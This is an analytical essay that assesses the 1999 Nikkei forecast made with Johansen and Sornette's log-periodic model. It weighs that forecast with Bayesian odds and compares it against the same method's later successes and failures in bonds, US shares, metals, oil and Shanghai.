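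Johansen and Sornette assessed their own forecast in *Evaluation of the quantitative prediction of a trend reversal* (2000). They reported that they had forecast a recovery in the Nikkei from a 14-year low of 13,232.74 on 5 January 1999 to about 20,500 a year later, a rise of about 50%. On 3 February 2000 the index was up 49.5%. They argued that this single case was enough to convince a neutral reader.

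The forecast was genuine and came out well, though less well than the 49.5% suggests.

### Three formulas for nine years of prices

With its critical time at the peak at the end of 1989, the basic seven-parameter formula described the Nikkei well until mid-1992, about 2.6 years. To go further Johansen and Sornette needed longer formulas, which they took from a technique in physics called a Landau expansion. It approximates an unknown relationship by a series of terms, and each extra term should keep the approximation usable further from the critical time. Two terms gave a formula with nine parameters, which they fitted to about 5.5 years of prices. Three terms gave the formula behind the forecast, with 11 parameters and all nine years:

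$$\ln p \approx A + \frac{\tau^{m}}{\sqrt{1+\left(\frac{\tau}{T_1}\right)^{2m}+\left(\frac{\tau}{T_2}\right)^{4m}}}\left\{B + C\cos\left[\omega\ln\tau + \frac{\Delta_1}{2m}\ln\left(1+\left(\frac{\tau}{T_1}\right)^{2m}\right)+\frac{\Delta_2}{4m}\ln\left(1+\left(\frac{\tau}{T_2}\right)^{4m}\right)+\varphi\right]\right\}$$

Here $\tau$ is the time since the peak. The frequency $\omega$ of the swings shifts by $\Delta_1$ around time $T_1$ and by $\Delta_2$ around $T_2$. Removing $T_2$ and $\Delta_2$ gives the nine-parameter formula, and also removing $T_1$ and $\Delta_1$ gives the basic one.

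| | First formula | Second formula | Third formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Years of data | 2.6 | 5.5 | 9 |
| $m$ | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.41 (kept from the second) |
| $\omega$ | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 (kept from the second) |
| $T_1$ | | 9.5 years | 4.3 years |
| $\Delta_1$ | | +4.9 | −3.1 |
| $T_2$ | | | 7.8 years |
| $\Delta_2$ | | | +23.4 |

Johansen and Sornette stressed how well the first two fits agree, and the fits do agree on $m$, $\omega$ and the date of the peak. The third fit can't add to that agreement because it takes all three values from the earlier fits. Johansen and Sornette were also reassured that the two changes of rhythm came in the right order and at plausible times, 4.3 and 7.8 years after the peak.

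The other entries in the table are less reassuring. The second formula has only one change in frequency, an increase at 9.5 years, well beyond the 5.5 years of data. In the third formula, the corresponding change is a decrease at 4.3 years. The two formulas therefore describe the mid-1990s quite differently, and only the third produced the forecast.

Johansen and Sornette disclosed much of this. They urged readers to take the exact form of the third formula "with some caution" and said it was meant only to describe the data well enough to extrapolate. They also reported that the second and third formulas each had several solutions, from which they picked the best one that met their criteria. They did not report where the other solutions would have put the Nikkei in 2000. If most of those curves also rose, the forecast was fairly robust, but if they scattered, picking the right one was partly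 luck.

The value of $\omega$, 4.9, is also a problem. It would have failed the rule that Sornette and Johansen later used in the Hong Kong scan. It means that each swing of the Nikkei lasted about 3.6 times as long as the one before, well above the factors in their earlier stock market cases. They suggested that depressions form a separate class. That is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the number, and the preprint's other antibubble, in gold prices after 1980, gave a factor of about 1.9.

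The preprint also includes a theory of why a long decline might have swings that slow over time. In the theory, the price moves one step at a time, and at some levels a fall is permanent because investors who have sold use the money to pay debts or move it to other markets. At other levels the price can rise or fall, and rare stretches of optimism interrupt the decline. Johansen and Sornette made the forecast entirely by extending the fitted curve, without using this theory.

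### What the preprint committed them to

The preprint's written forecast is general. The caption to its Nikkei chart ends by saying that the index "should increase as the year 2000 is approached". The figure of 20,500 comes from the extended curve and appears nowhere in the text. A reader could not easily have recomputed it, because the caption omits several of the third formula's parameter values. The preprint therefore fixed the index, the direction and a rough date in advance, but it showed the size of the rise only as a line on a chart and set no criterion for failure.

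The later description of the starting point, 13,232.74, as the lowest close in 14 years is also inaccurate. The Japan Times' *Nikkei hits 29 month low* (2001) described a fall at the end of February 2001. A 29-month low at that date implies that the index had closed lower in the autumn of 1998 than it did on 5 January 1999.

The market was no longer falling when the forecast came out, although Johansen and Sornette recalled that it was. The Bank of Japan (1999), using information up to 19 January, noted that share prices had weakened around the turn of the year but appeared to have reversed direction. The Independent reported that the Nikkei closed at 14,450.06 on 27 January, two days after the upload, which was 9.2% above the January low. The rebound did not affect the curve, since the data ended on 31 December, but a sceptic can verify only the upload date, by which time the turn had begun.

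### The outcome depends on the starting date

The Nikkei fell before it rose. On 2 March it closed at 13,921.06, according to The Independent's *Around the World's Markets* (1999), 3.7% lower than in the week of the upload. Later that month it rose about 10% in one week, and on 6 May it reached 17,300.61, its highest close since October 1997. It ended 1999 at its high for the year.

Scoring the forecast requires a starting level, an end date and a target. The table uses the January low, which Johansen and Sornette chose, and the close of 27 January, which is the confirmed close nearest to publication. The later closes come from CNNfn market reports: *Asian markets climb in '99* (1999) for December, *Techs boost Asian markets* (2000) for January, CNNfn (2000) for February and *Nikkei leads Asia markets* (2000) for April. The last row comes from The Japan Times' *Nikkei dives to new postbubble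 low* (2001).

| Date | Close | Change from the low of 5 January 1999 | Change from 27 January 1999 | Distance from 20,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 1999 | 18,934.34 | +43.1% | +31.0% | 7.6% below |
| 25 January 2000 | about 18,900 | +43% | +31% | 8% below |
| 3 February 2000 | 19,786.42 | +49.5% | +36.9% | 3.5% below |
| 3 April 2000 | 20,726.99 | +56.6% | +43.4% | 1.1% above |
| 12 March 2001 | 12,171.37 | −8.0% | −15.8% | 40.6% below |

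The 49.5% gain is correct, but it is the most flattering figure available on the day they wrote. It covers the 13 months from the low on 5 January, which nobody could have recognised as a low that day and which came 20 days before the forecast was public. A reader who bought Japanese shares when the preprint appeared and sold exactly a year later would have made about 31%. That is still an excellent return, and about three quarters of the 42% that the forecast implied from that level.

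The target is somewhat imprecise. A rise from 13,232.74 to 20,500 is 55%, not 50%. Johansen and Sornette probably measured the "about 50%" from the last price in the fit, since the index ended 1998 at 13,842.17 and 20,500 is 48% above that. They then compared it with a gain measured from the lower price six days later.

At the end of 1999 the Nikkei was 1,566 points short of 20,500. It passed that level by the beginning of April 2000, more than 14 months after publication. Whether this counts as a hit depends on how much delay is allowed in a forecast for "a year later", and nobody had specified that.

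### What speaks for the forecast

Despite all this, the forecast is better than most. It was publicly available on a server whose dates the forecasters did not control, and it was about one named index. A simple prediction that the Nikkei would stay at its 27 January level would have missed the year-end close by 4,484 points, nearly three times the error of the 20,500 forecast.

The forecasters and their colleagues also discussed the forecast publicly while it could still fail, which suggests they did not plan to hide a failure. The physicist Dietrich Stauffer mentioned it in a German physics magazine in May 1999. That September, in *Market Fluctuations II*, Sornette, Stauffer and Takayasu compared the forecast curve with the index up to the 21st of the month. They joked that one of them would not survive a fall in the Nikkei because another had invested in Japan on the strength of the forecast.

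The forecast also went against the prevailing mood. Johansen and Sornette quote the economist Paul Krugman, who wrote in the *Financial Times* five days before the upload that Japan was "heading for the edge of the cliff". There was reason to be cautious about any rally, since the Los Angeles Times (1998) had reported that the Nikkei rose 18% between 12 January and 2 March 1998 and then lost most of that gain, and that every Japanese rally of the 1990s had been short-lived.

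Their claim about precision is weaker than it looks. They wrote that the curve had stayed within ±2% of the data for ten years, including the year after the fit ended, but the 2% can only refer to the logarithm of the index, which is what the formula gives. With the published parameter values, the curve's crests were more than three years apart by 1998, so it could not have followed an 18% rise in seven weeks to within 2% of the price. The logarithm of 20,500 is about 9.93, and 2% of that is 0.2, or about 20% of the index, so the band around 20,500 runs from roughly 16,800 to 25,000. By the same measure, an index that had stayed at its January low all year would have been within 4% of the actual one at the end of December.

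Sornette later claimed that the forecast had also predicted the reversal of early 2000, and therefore several changes of trend. The Nikkei did fall from 20,726.99 on 3 April 2000, losing 11% in three weeks and 41% by March 2001, when it reached its lowest close since July 1985. Part of the early fall coincided with a change in the index, which replaced 30 of its 225 members on 24 April, as described in CNNfn's *Tokyo avoids Asian slump* (2000).

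The preprint offered a forecast for the "general trend of 1999 and 2000", so the plotted curve could have shown a downturn, but the text contained no prediction of one. In their evaluation of February 2000, two months before the peak, Johansen and Sornette discussed how long the Nikkei would go on following the curve, but they did not warn of a downturn there either. If the curve showed the downturn, they deserve some credit for it, but less than for the rise of 1999, which they predicted in words.

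### Can one case convince a neutral reader?

Johansen and Sornette conceded that by the usual statistical standards one case carries almost no weight. They proposed to use Bayes' theorem instead, a rule for how far new evidence should change a belief. If $M$ is the claim that the model is right and $D$ is the event that the Nikkei's trend changed from falling to rising, then

$$P(M\mid D) = \frac{P(D\mid M)\,P(M)}{P(D\mid M)\,P(M)+P(D\mid \text{not }M)\,P(\text{not }M)}$$

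$P(M)$ is the prior, the probability the reader gave the claim before the event, and $P(M\mid D)$ is the probability the reader should give it afterwards. They set the chance of a reversal at 95% if the model is right and 5% if it is wrong, so a neutral reader who starts at 50% ends at 95%.

The calculation is easier to follow in odds. The likelihood ratio is how probable the event is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Here it is 0.95/0.05, or 19. The reader multiplies the prior odds by this ratio, so odds of 1 to 1 become 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. A sceptic who starts at 1% has odds of 1 to 99, which become 19 to 99, or 16%.

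The arithmetic is right, but the result depends almost entirely on the 5%. Johansen and Sornette chose that figure to represent "the general atmosphere of disbelief that Japan would recover". They cited Krugman and an October 1998 Reuters poll in which only two of 30 economists expected growth in the fiscal year 1998–99. The poll's forecast for the following year was 0.1% growth.

These are forecasts of economic growth, and share prices often move differently. On 12 March 2001 Japan's government reported that the economy had grown by 0.8% in the last quarter of 2000, and the Nikkei fell by 457 points to its lowest close in over 15 years. Share prices also reflect what investors already expect. If nearly everyone is gloomy, people have already sold, and shares can rise when the news is less bad than they feared. General pessimism about the economy is therefore a poor guide to whether shares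 will go up over the next year, and it does not justify putting the chance at 5%.

Johansen and Sornette counted any change of trend from falling to rising, with no minimum size. According to the official year-end closes, the Nikkei rose in 32 of the 49 calendar years from 1950 to 1998, and in three of the nine years after the 1989 peak. A probability of 50% is a reasonable compromise for an event this loosely defined, and it lowers the likelihood ratio to 1.9. The neutral reader then goes from 50% to 66%, and the sceptic from 1% to 1.9%.

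Counting the 2000 downturn as a second, equally good and independent success would multiply the ratio by another 1.9, raising the neutral reader's probability to 78% and the sceptic's to 3.5%.

### How often the Nikkei rises by 30% in a year

Johansen and Sornette could fairly answer that the Nikkei rose a lot, by about 31% in the year after publication. The relevant base rate is therefore how often the index rises at least 30% in a year.

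From 1950 to 1998 that happened in 11 of 49 calendar years, or 22%. Most of these were in the high-growth decades before 1973, and the last was 1988. After the 1989 peak, only two of the 35 years from 1990 to 2025, excluding 1999, qualify (2005 and 2013), or about 6%. The index made its largest ever gain in points in 2025, according to Nikkei's *Monthly Newsletter Vol.73* (2026), but that was a rise of 26.18%, which is too small to qualify.

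The next table keeps their 95% for the chance if the model is right, and changes only the chance if it is wrong.

| Chance of the event if the model is wrong | Likelihood ratio | Reader starting at 50% | Reader starting at 10% | Reader starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (Johansen and Sornette) | 19 | 95% | 68% | 16% |
| 6% (rise of 30% or more, 1990–2025 without 1999) | 17 | 94% | 65% | 14% |
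| 22% (rise of 30% or more, 1950–1998) | 4.2 | 81% | 32% | 4.1% |
| 50% (any change of trend) | 1.9 | 66% | 17% | 1.9% |

Their 5% is defensible as an estimate of how often a mature Japanese market rises by 30% in a year. But it applies to a different event from the one they defined, and it comes from the price record, not the economists' mood. Using the stricter event of a 30% rise also means reconsidering the 95%. The band reaches down to 16,800, so the model could be right even if the index rose only 16% from its level at publication. If a correct model would produce a rise of 30% or more only three times in four, the ratios in the second and third rows drop to about 13 and 3.3.

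The index ended 1999 within 8% of 20,500, which is a still stricter event. The index rose by a corresponding amount, between 31% and 53%, in seven of the 49 calendar years up to 1998 and in one of the 35 later years. If the model is right and its error band is about 20% either way, the index should land that close perhaps half the time. The ratio is then about 3.5 on the older record and 17 on the newer one, nearly the same as before. The forecast gets little extra credit for precision because the model's error band is so wide.

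### A correct prediction and a correct model

Johansen and Sornette also define their two hypotheses inconsistently. They first define them as the claims that "our prediction of a trend reversal is correct or that it is wrong". On that definition the calculation is uninformative, because once the trend has reversed, the probability that the prediction was correct is 100%, whatever one's prior belief. A few lines later they use the same symbol for the much larger claim that the model is correct, which implies that herding since 1990 governed the Nikkei's decline and that the decline followed a log-periodic course.

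The Nikkei's rise in 1999 can also be explained without a log-periodic curve. In February the finance ministry decided to issue fewer government bonds and let the yen weaken, and banks led the market up, according to CNNfn's *Tokyo shares finish firm* (1999). The Japan Times' *Nikkei surges to 17300 on new stimulus hopes* (1999) attributed the jump in May to expectations of more government spending. Technology shares were rising across Asia that year, and Seoul and Singapore gained more than Tokyo.

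Alexander Kinmont, an analyst at Morgan Stanley Dean Witter, made much the same call without the model. In March 1999 he announced that the bear market that began in December 1989 had ended on 5 March, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Keeping Track* (1999). His call came later than Johansen and Sornette's, and the newspaper mentions no target. For the next year it looked just as accurate as theirs, although the index fell below its 1999 lows in 2001. The rise of 1999 cannot distinguish the log-periodic model from whatever method Kinmont used, or from the simple idea that a market that has lost 60% will eventually bounce. When two claims predict the same event equally strongly, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, so the event does not favor either one.

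A 50% prior is not neutral, because it gives one 11-parameter model the same weight as all other accounts of the Japanese market combined. A reader who thinks nine other accounts are equally plausible should start at 10%, which leads to a final probability between 17% and 68% in the table.

Bayes' theorem should also lower confidence when a forecast fails. With Johansen and Sornette's figures, a year without a reversal would have had a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.95, taking a reader who started at 50% down to 5%. But they left themselves a way to avoid that conclusion when they wrote in the evaluation that the Nikkei must "break away" from the curve at some point even if the underlying model remains valid, because the third formula becomes less accurate with time. That is true of any approximation, but they did not say when the break would come. If a break in 1999 would have been acceptable,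 the chance of the reversal under a correct model was below 95%, and the success is proportionally weaker evidence. If a break in 1999 would have counted against the model, one such failure cancels one success, and the same method's failed forecast for the United States returns the reader to 50%.

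## The same method's other forecasts

The log-periodic model looks most convincing when the Nikkei forecast of January 1999 is considered alone. Researchers also used the model, or closely related ones, to make forecasts before and after that date. Some came true and some failed, and the public did not always learn of the failures from the forecasters.

### Japanese government bonds, 1995

In the summer of 1995, Johansen fitted the log-periodic formula to the price of Japanese government bonds, and the fit pointed to a crash. Capital Fund Management, a French firm that trades on statistical models, bet on one. *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?* (Laloux, Potters and colleagues, 1999), written by physicists with ties to the firm, first made the bet public. One of them, Jean-Pierre Aguilar, had bought $1 million of put options, which gain value when a price falls, with less than 1% of the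 money the firm managed. The crash did not come, and Aguilar avoided a loss only by what the group called delicate trading.

Laloux and colleagues brought up the bond forecast because Sornette and others had left it out when they reported a profitable option bet on the market fall of October 1997. They argued that the method had worked once and failed once, and that readers had heard only about the success. They did not claim that one failure refuted the theory.

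Laloux, Potters and colleagues wrongly reported that the forecast was for the end of May. Johansen replied in *Comment on "Are financial crashes predictable?"* that he had done the analysis in July and that the critical time was about 19 August. In *Reply to Johansen's comment*, they admitted the mistake, having found that the trades began on 13 July, but maintained that they had first heard of the forecast in May. Johansen said in *Remarks on reply to Johansen's comment* that this was also wrong, because the analysis used no data from before June.

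The correction made the forecast look much better. By Johansen's figures, the bonds peaked on 16 August, three days before the critical time, and then lost 15.2% over 35 trading days. He accepted that this was too slow to be a crash in the usual sense, but argued that it was still abnormal. He counted drawdowns in the bond price from 1992 to early 1999, ignoring rebounds of less than 2%. The slide of 1995 contained a drawdown of 9.5%, which was 1.3 percentage points larger than the next largest and did not fit the curve that described the ordinary ones.

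Laloux and colleagues replied that no theory supports that curve. They cited studies of price changes suggesting that very large moves are more common than the curve implies, in which case the slide would not stand out. They added that bond markets sometimes crash suddenly, as German bond futures did on 8 and 9 October 1998, and that the Japanese price had risen more just before the slide than it fell during it. Johansen answered that the cited studies had measured returns over fixed intervals, which are hard to compare with drawdowns, and that under his own counting rule the largest unbroken rise was only 4.2%.

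Johansen's later work with Sornette weakens his position. In *Endogenous versus Exogenous Crashes in Financial Markets* (2002), they searched the same bond series, from January 1992 to March 1999, for abnormal drawdowns and listed three, all from 1998 and 1999. The 1995 slide is not among them, so whether it counts as abnormal depends on how drawdowns are measured.

The bond forecast was accurate to within three days about the turning point, but it failed as a forecast of a crash, which is what Aguilar paid for. A put option is worth nothing if the price is above the agreed level when the option expires, so the buyer needs the fall to be both large and quick. Johansen recalled that the forecasters had considered the experiment a "partial success" at the time, partly because it lost no money. Nobody had published a rule for scoring it before August 1995, and the argument seven years later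 was largely about what the rule should have been.

### October 1997

Several groups forecast the fall of October 1997. According to Sornette, on 17 September 1997 his group registered a forecast of turmoil at the end of October with a French office that protects software and inventions. In *Econophysics in Belgium. The first (?) 15 years* (2012), Marcel Ausloos, one of a group of physicists at Liège, recalls giving an interview in August, after which a magazine said that the crash would come by the end of October. But the group's fits had put the critical time in November or December. Laloux and colleagues had also worked out a date near the end of October, but thought the evidence too thin to bet on.

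On 27 October the S&P 500 lost about 7% in a day and closed 10.8% below its high three weeks earlier. Sornette reports a 400% profit in two weeks on put options.

Laloux and colleagues objected that the market had not considered the fall very unlikely. A 400% profit means the options returned five times their cost. If option prices are roughly fair, they argued, the market must have put the chance of such a fall at about one in five.

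This argument is broadly right but slightly too harsh. If an option costs what it pays on average, the chance that it pays at least five times its cost can't be more than one in five, but it can be less, and past falls suggest that it was. By Yardeni and colleagues' dates, the S&P 500 has begun a fall of 10% or more about once every 20 months since 1928, so the chance that one would begin between mid-September and mid-December was about one in seven. Correctly forecasting an event with a one-in-seven chance is respectable evidence, though much weaker than correctly forecasting one with the one-in-20 chance that Johansen and Sornette assumed for the Nikkei.

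It is less clear that the event was the one the model describes. The index rebounded strongly the next day and reached a new record about a month later. One of the group's fits had put the critical time in mid-December, when the index was close to that record. In *Crashes as Critical Points* (2000), Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette granted that the crash had not really occurred, but said this was consistent with their model, which always leaves some chance that a bubble ends without a crash. The model does allow for that, but this means they could have claimed support from a crash, a brief fall or no fall at all.

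Laloux and colleagues also tried a test that needs no curve fitting. If the swings of a price speed up towards a critical time, the gaps between successive lows should shrink by a constant factor. They picked five prominent lows in the S&P 500 between 1994 and October 1997, with gaps of 403, 182, 97 and 44 days, each about half the one before. From the first three gaps they could have forecast that the next would be 48 days, give or take four, and it was 44.

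This is impressive, but the same rule also predicted another low about 20 days later, near the end of November, and perhaps one more nine days after that. Neither occurred. The Hong Kong index had lows on the same dates, but also at least two obvious ones that don't fit the pattern. Johansen called the exercise "eye-balling" because the analyst chooses which lows to count. This criticism is fair, but it applies to the successful part of the test as well as the failed part.

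### March 1998

Two other physicists, Gluzman and Yukalov, used a related method that also borrows from the physics of critical points. It extrapolates the next monthly price from the previous three to five instead of fitting log-periodic swings. In *Renormalization Group Analysis of October Market Crashes* they presented it as a way to predict crashes, including the one in October 1997. They then forecast that the S&P 500 would fall 13% in March 1998, but it rose 5%.

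Laloux and colleagues tested the method on the S&P 500 from 1990 to early 1998 and compared it with the simplest benchmark, the assumption that next month's price will equal this month's.

| Method | Average error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| Extrapolation from 3 months | 7.5% | 10.0% |
| Extrapolation from 4 months | 5.8% | 11.3% |
| Extrapolation from 5 months | 12.3% | 17.0% |

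The paper states that the method's errors were at least three times the benchmark's, but its own figures put them at between two and five times, which is still very poor. This test is much stronger evidence about the method than the single failure in March 1998, because it scores about a hundred forecasts.

Gluzman and Yukalov had allowed for failure in advance by saying that their method does not apply to a market under strong outside influence. But they gave no way to tell beforehand when a market is under such influence.

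### The S&P 500, 2002 to 2004

The fullest test of the method after the Nikkei forecast was on the US market. The S&P 500 had been falling since 2000, and its path looked strikingly like the Nikkei's 11 years earlier. In *The US 2000-2002 Market Descent*, Sornette and Zhou (2002) fitted the antibubble formula to prices up to 24 August 2002 and found a critical time of about 9 August 2000. They expected the decline to continue, interrupted by rallies. They forecast that the market would rise until the end of 2002 or early 2003, then fall strongly until some time in the first half of 2004 before recovering.

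They supported this with a calculation much like the one Laloux and colleagues had done for 1997. The gaps between five sharp lows had grown from 69 days to 105, 170 and 305. Extending the series put the next low at about 21 January 2004.

Zhou and Sornette (2003), in *Renormalization group analysis of the 2000-2002 anti-bubble*, refined and quantified the forecast using data up to 8 January 2003. They predicted that the index would peak at about 1,000 in the first quarter of 2003, stay fairly flat for some months and then drop to 650 in early or mid 2004. They also tested the model by fitting it to data up to each of ten earlier dates and extrapolating. It correctly predicted the direction of the index 20 to 70 days ahead about 75% of the time. But they had chosen the model's form, with six cosine terms rising and falling in step, by studying prices up to August 2002, which covers most of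 the period they then "forecast". They acknowledged that such tests differ from real forecasts, writing that "only forward predictions constitute the ultimate proof of our claims".

Here is what the index did.

| Period | Forecast | S&P 500 close |
|---|---|---|
| 23 August 2002 | Last price in the first forecast | 940.86 |
| 9 October 2002 | Overall rise | 776.76, the low of the whole decline |
| 31 December 2002 | Overall rise | 879.82 |
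| First quarter of 2003 | Peak of about 1,000 | Highest close 931.66 |
| 31 December 2003 | Falling, or about to fall | 1,111.92 |
| First half of 2004 | Low of about 650 | Lowest close 1,084.10 |
| 30 June 2004 | Low reached or close | 1,140.84 |

The forecast failed. The lowest close in the first half of 2004 was 67% above 650. Someone who had predicted in January 2003 that the index would stay at about 910 would have missed its June 2004 level by 231 points, less than half the error of a forecast of 650. The decline had ended in October 2002, six weeks after the first forecast and before the second.

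Sornette and Zhou posted the forecast on a university web page and updated it every month next to the actual index, so that anyone could check it. In March 2003 they wrote in *The US 2000-2003 Market Descent* that they had correctly predicted the recovery up to the end of 2002 but had missed the severe drop that followed, which they blamed on the approaching war in Iraq. They stood by the forecast and asked readers to judge it over the whole period to the summer of 2004.

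Whether the index recovered by the end of 2002 depends on the starting date. It ended the year above its July and October lows but 6.5% below its level on the last day of data used in the forecast.

The progress report was part of a reply to Johansen, who by then disagreed with Sornette about the method. Johansen had objected to the added cosine terms and to Sornette and Zhou's decision to drop the requirement that the exponent $m$ be below 1. He had also argued that the Nikkei forecast rested on nine years of data and the American one on less than three. He further objected that $\omega$, the parameter for how fast the swings change, was between 10 and 12 in the S&P 500 fits. That was about twice the usual value and outside the range of 6 to 9 that he and Sornette had required in their scan of Hong Kong prices. Sornette and Zhou answered that the swings had a second rhythm at double the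 frequency of the first, and that either can dominate. This may be right, but it allows the model to fit two ranges of $\omega$ instead of one.

### Dollars, pounds, euros and gold

Zhou and Sornette then designed a test that could show that their forecast no longer held, which is unusual for forecasters. In *Testing the Stability of the 2000 US Stock Market "Antibubble"* they took the index up to 15 August 2003 and simulated the next six months in several ways. In some simulations the antibubble continued, with realistic noise, and in others the index moved at random and ended anywhere from 800 to 1,200. They refitted the formula to each simulated series and recorded how much its parameters changed.

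The formula's parameters barely moved in simulated series where the antibubble continued, but moved a lot in those where the index wandered at random. The researchers then refit the formula to real prices up to 15 February 2004 and compared the result with both groups. It resembled the random series on every parameter but one, which carried no useful information. They concluded that the antibubble had ended in the United States, and that it takes three to six months to recognise such an ending.

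The episode would have been a clear failure, reported by the forecasters themselves, if they had not then repriced the index. They argued that interest rate cuts by the US Federal Reserve had weakened the dollar and hidden the pattern, so they fitted the formula to the S&P 500 in eight units: US dollars, Canadian dollars, Hong Kong dollars, pounds, euros, yen, gold and silver. Compared with the fit in US dollars, the fits were worse in yen and silver, similar in Canadian dollars, Hong Kong dollars and gold, and, they wrote, "much more convincing" in pounds and euros. They concluded that the antibubble was still under way for a European investor and for someone who measures wealth in gold.

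It is reasonable to ask whether the pattern continued in units other than the dollar, since an American share was worth less to a European in 2004 than its dollar price suggests. But the evidence is thin. They reported typical fit errors for four of the units. With the more flexible formula, which they said the data now required, the error was 0.037 in pounds, 0.043 in dollars, 0.045 in euros and 0.050 in gold. Only the pound gave a better fit than the dollar, in which the pattern had supposedly ended. They also said that their test for a continuing antibubble was positive for European investors, but left out the results for brevity.

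The forecast also fails when the S&P 500 is measured in other currencies or in gold. It called for a drop from 941 to 650, or 31%. Between August 2002 and the end of June 2004, the index lost roughly 3% in euros, because the euro rose from about $0.97 to about $1.22. Over the same period it rose slightly in pounds and fell about 6% in gold.

The larger problem is that being able to choose the unit makes any test easier to pass. Suppose a false pattern has a 20% chance of appearing to continue in any one unit. Someone who can pick from four unrelated units will find it continuing in at least one of them 59% of the time. Eight units give fewer than eight separate chances, because the Hong Kong dollar is pegged to the US dollar and the others often move together, but they certainly give more than one. The choice also came after the dollar forecast had failed. Johansen and Sornette scored the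 Nikkei forecast in yen, and nobody had a reason to look at it in pounds, because it had already succeeded.

A forecaster who thinks the pound is the right unit can publish a new forecast in pounds, with a level and a date. Zhou and Sornette extended their curves for the S&P 500 priced in pounds to the end of 2005, and a similar curve for the FTSE 100, the main index of British shares, to the beginning of that year. In July 2004 they described the antibubble in European markets as "right on track", but they stated no target in words. The FTSE 100 rose 7.5% in 2004 and 16.7% in 2005.

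### One success and one failure

With Johansen and Sornette's chances of 95% and 5%, the Nikkei success multiplies a reader's odds by 19, and the failure of the American forecast divides them by 19. A neutral reader's odds after both results are

$$\frac{0.50}{0.50}\times\frac{0.95}{0.05}\times\frac{0.05}{0.95}=1\times 19\times\frac{1}{19}=1$$

so the reader is back at 50%.

The success and the failure cancel exactly only if a correct model is right 95% of the time. If a correct model is right only 70% of the time, the success multiplies the odds by 0.70/0.05, or 14, and the failure multiplies them by 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32. The reader ends up about 82% confident in the model. One success in two attempts is therefore good evidence for a method that is often wrong, provided that the successes would be unlikely by chance.

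That condition is the weak part of the argument. If the Nikkei's change of trend had a 50% chance of happening anyway, a reader who follows the modest defender ends at 31%, and one who accepts Johansen and Sornette's 95% ends at 9%.

### Stocks, metals and oil from 2008

A group in Kraków, Poland, has made many dated forecasts with a stricter version of the model. They fix the factor by which the swings shorten at 2 for every market and period, whereas others adjust this parameter. *Current log-periodic view on future world market development* (Drożdż, Kwapień and colleagues, 2008) contains three forecasts, two made with data up to February 2008 and one in a note added that June.

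Their forecast for shares failed badly. They put the end of the bull market at about 1 November 2009 and expected prices to rise through the spring and summer of 2008. The S&P 500 had already peaked on 9 October 2007, and by 9 March 2009 it had lost 57%. It rose between March and May 2008 but then fell through the summer.

The forecast for precious metals was good. Gold, silver and platinum were expected to reach a turning point around 26 March 2008 and then see at least a serious correction, perhaps of 20% to 30%. Gold peaked on 17 March and had lost nearly 30% by late October. If this was only a correction, prices were expected to go much higher later, with the rise lasting another three or four years. Gold reached its next great peak in September 2011, three and a half years after the March 2008 peak. But in late 2009 Drożdż and a colleague had moved the expected end of the long rise to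 around the close of 2010.

The oil forecast was the best of the three. On 23 June 2008, with the price near its record, they wrote that the surge would end by 11 July and that oil would probably drop below $100 during the summer. Oil's highest daily close, about $145, was on 3 July, and it closed below $100 in mid-September. They also expected the longer rise to resume and reach similar or higher prices by late summer 2010, but oil was then at about $75.

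In *World stock market*, Drożdż and Oświęcimka (2009) forecast when that year's rally would end and then revised the date twice. On 25 August 2009 they posted charts that put the end of the rally in the last ten days of September, with a significant correction to follow. Markets fell 4% to 5% and then passed their September highs. On 26 October they moved the date to 28 October. Markets fell 5% to 6% in the United States and Asia and up to 10% in Europe, then recovered. On 12 November they moved it again, to the turn of February and March 2010. The S&P 500 kept rising until 23 April and then lost 16% by early July.

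They reported each result honestly. A fall began close to two of the dates, but shares fall by 5% several times in most years, so a dip of that size near a given date is weak evidence for the method. Their gold forecast in the same paper did better. They expected a peak around 28 November 2009, and gold peaked on 2 December, then lost about 13% over the next two months.

Fixing the factor at 2 removed less freedom than it seems to. The rally of 2009 began in March, but Drożdż and Oświęcimka started counting its swings from a much less obvious low in late April, partly because only this start gives a factor of 2. They also presented the stock market's peak at the end of 2007 as a case the model fits well, without mentioning the earlier forecast that the same bull market would last until November 2009.

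The Warsaw index moved sideways in September 2009 while larger markets rose. The forecasters suspected that Polish investors had heard their forecast and sold. A warning can change its own outcome in this way, but the only evidence that this one did is one index's movement over one month.

### Shanghai and Sornette's group

In July 2009 Sornette and colleagues forecast that the rise in Shanghai shares would most likely end between 17 and 27 July. The index peaked on 4 August, eight days after that window closed, and lost 23% by the end of the month. It had recovered most of the loss by November. This is one of the method's better results, because eight days is a small error for such a forecast and a 23% fall in four weeks is a crash by most definitions.

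The group also says it warned in advance of the end of the 2008 oil surge and of Shanghai's peaks in October 2007 and June 2015. All three were bubbles in the ordinary sense, and prices then fell by more than 40%. But the forecasters wrote the accounts of these successes themselves, after the event.

### The forecasts side by side

The table puts the Nikkei forecast back among the others that came with a date and a claim.

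| Forecast made | Claim | Outcome | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1995 | Crash in Japanese government bonds around 19 August | Peak on 16 August, then a slow slide of 15.2% | Laloux and colleagues, who had the date wrong, then Johansen |
| September 1997 | Turmoil in US shares at the end of October | One-day fall of 7%, new record about a month later | Sornette |
| Early 1998 | S&P 500 down 13% in March | Up 5% | Laloux and colleagues |
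| January 1999 | Nikkei to rise to about 20,500 in a year | Up about 31% in the year after publication, 8% short of the target | Johansen and Sornette |
| August 2002 and January 2003 | S&P 500 down to about 650 by mid 2004 | Lowest close of early 2004 was 1,084 | Zhou and Sornette, as an end to the decline in dollars only |
| February 2008 | World bull market until about November 2009 | S&P 500 down 57% from October 2007 to March 2009 | Nobody in the group's 2009 paper |
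| February 2008 | Precious metals to turn around 26 March | Gold peaked on 17 March and lost nearly 30% | Drożdż and colleagues |
| June 2008 | Oil to turn by 11 July, then fall below $100 | Peak on 3 July, below $100 in September | Price records |
| July 2009 | Shanghai shares to turn between 17 and 27 July | Peak on 4 August, then a fall of 23% | Sornette's group |
| August 2009 | World shares to turn in late September | Fall of 4% to 5%, then new highs | Drożdż and Oświęcimka |
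| October 2009 | World shares to turn around 28 October | Fall of 5% to 10%, then a recovery | Drożdż and Oświęcimka |
| November 2009 | World shares to turn in February or March 2010 | S&P 500 peaked on 23 April, then lost 16% | Price records |
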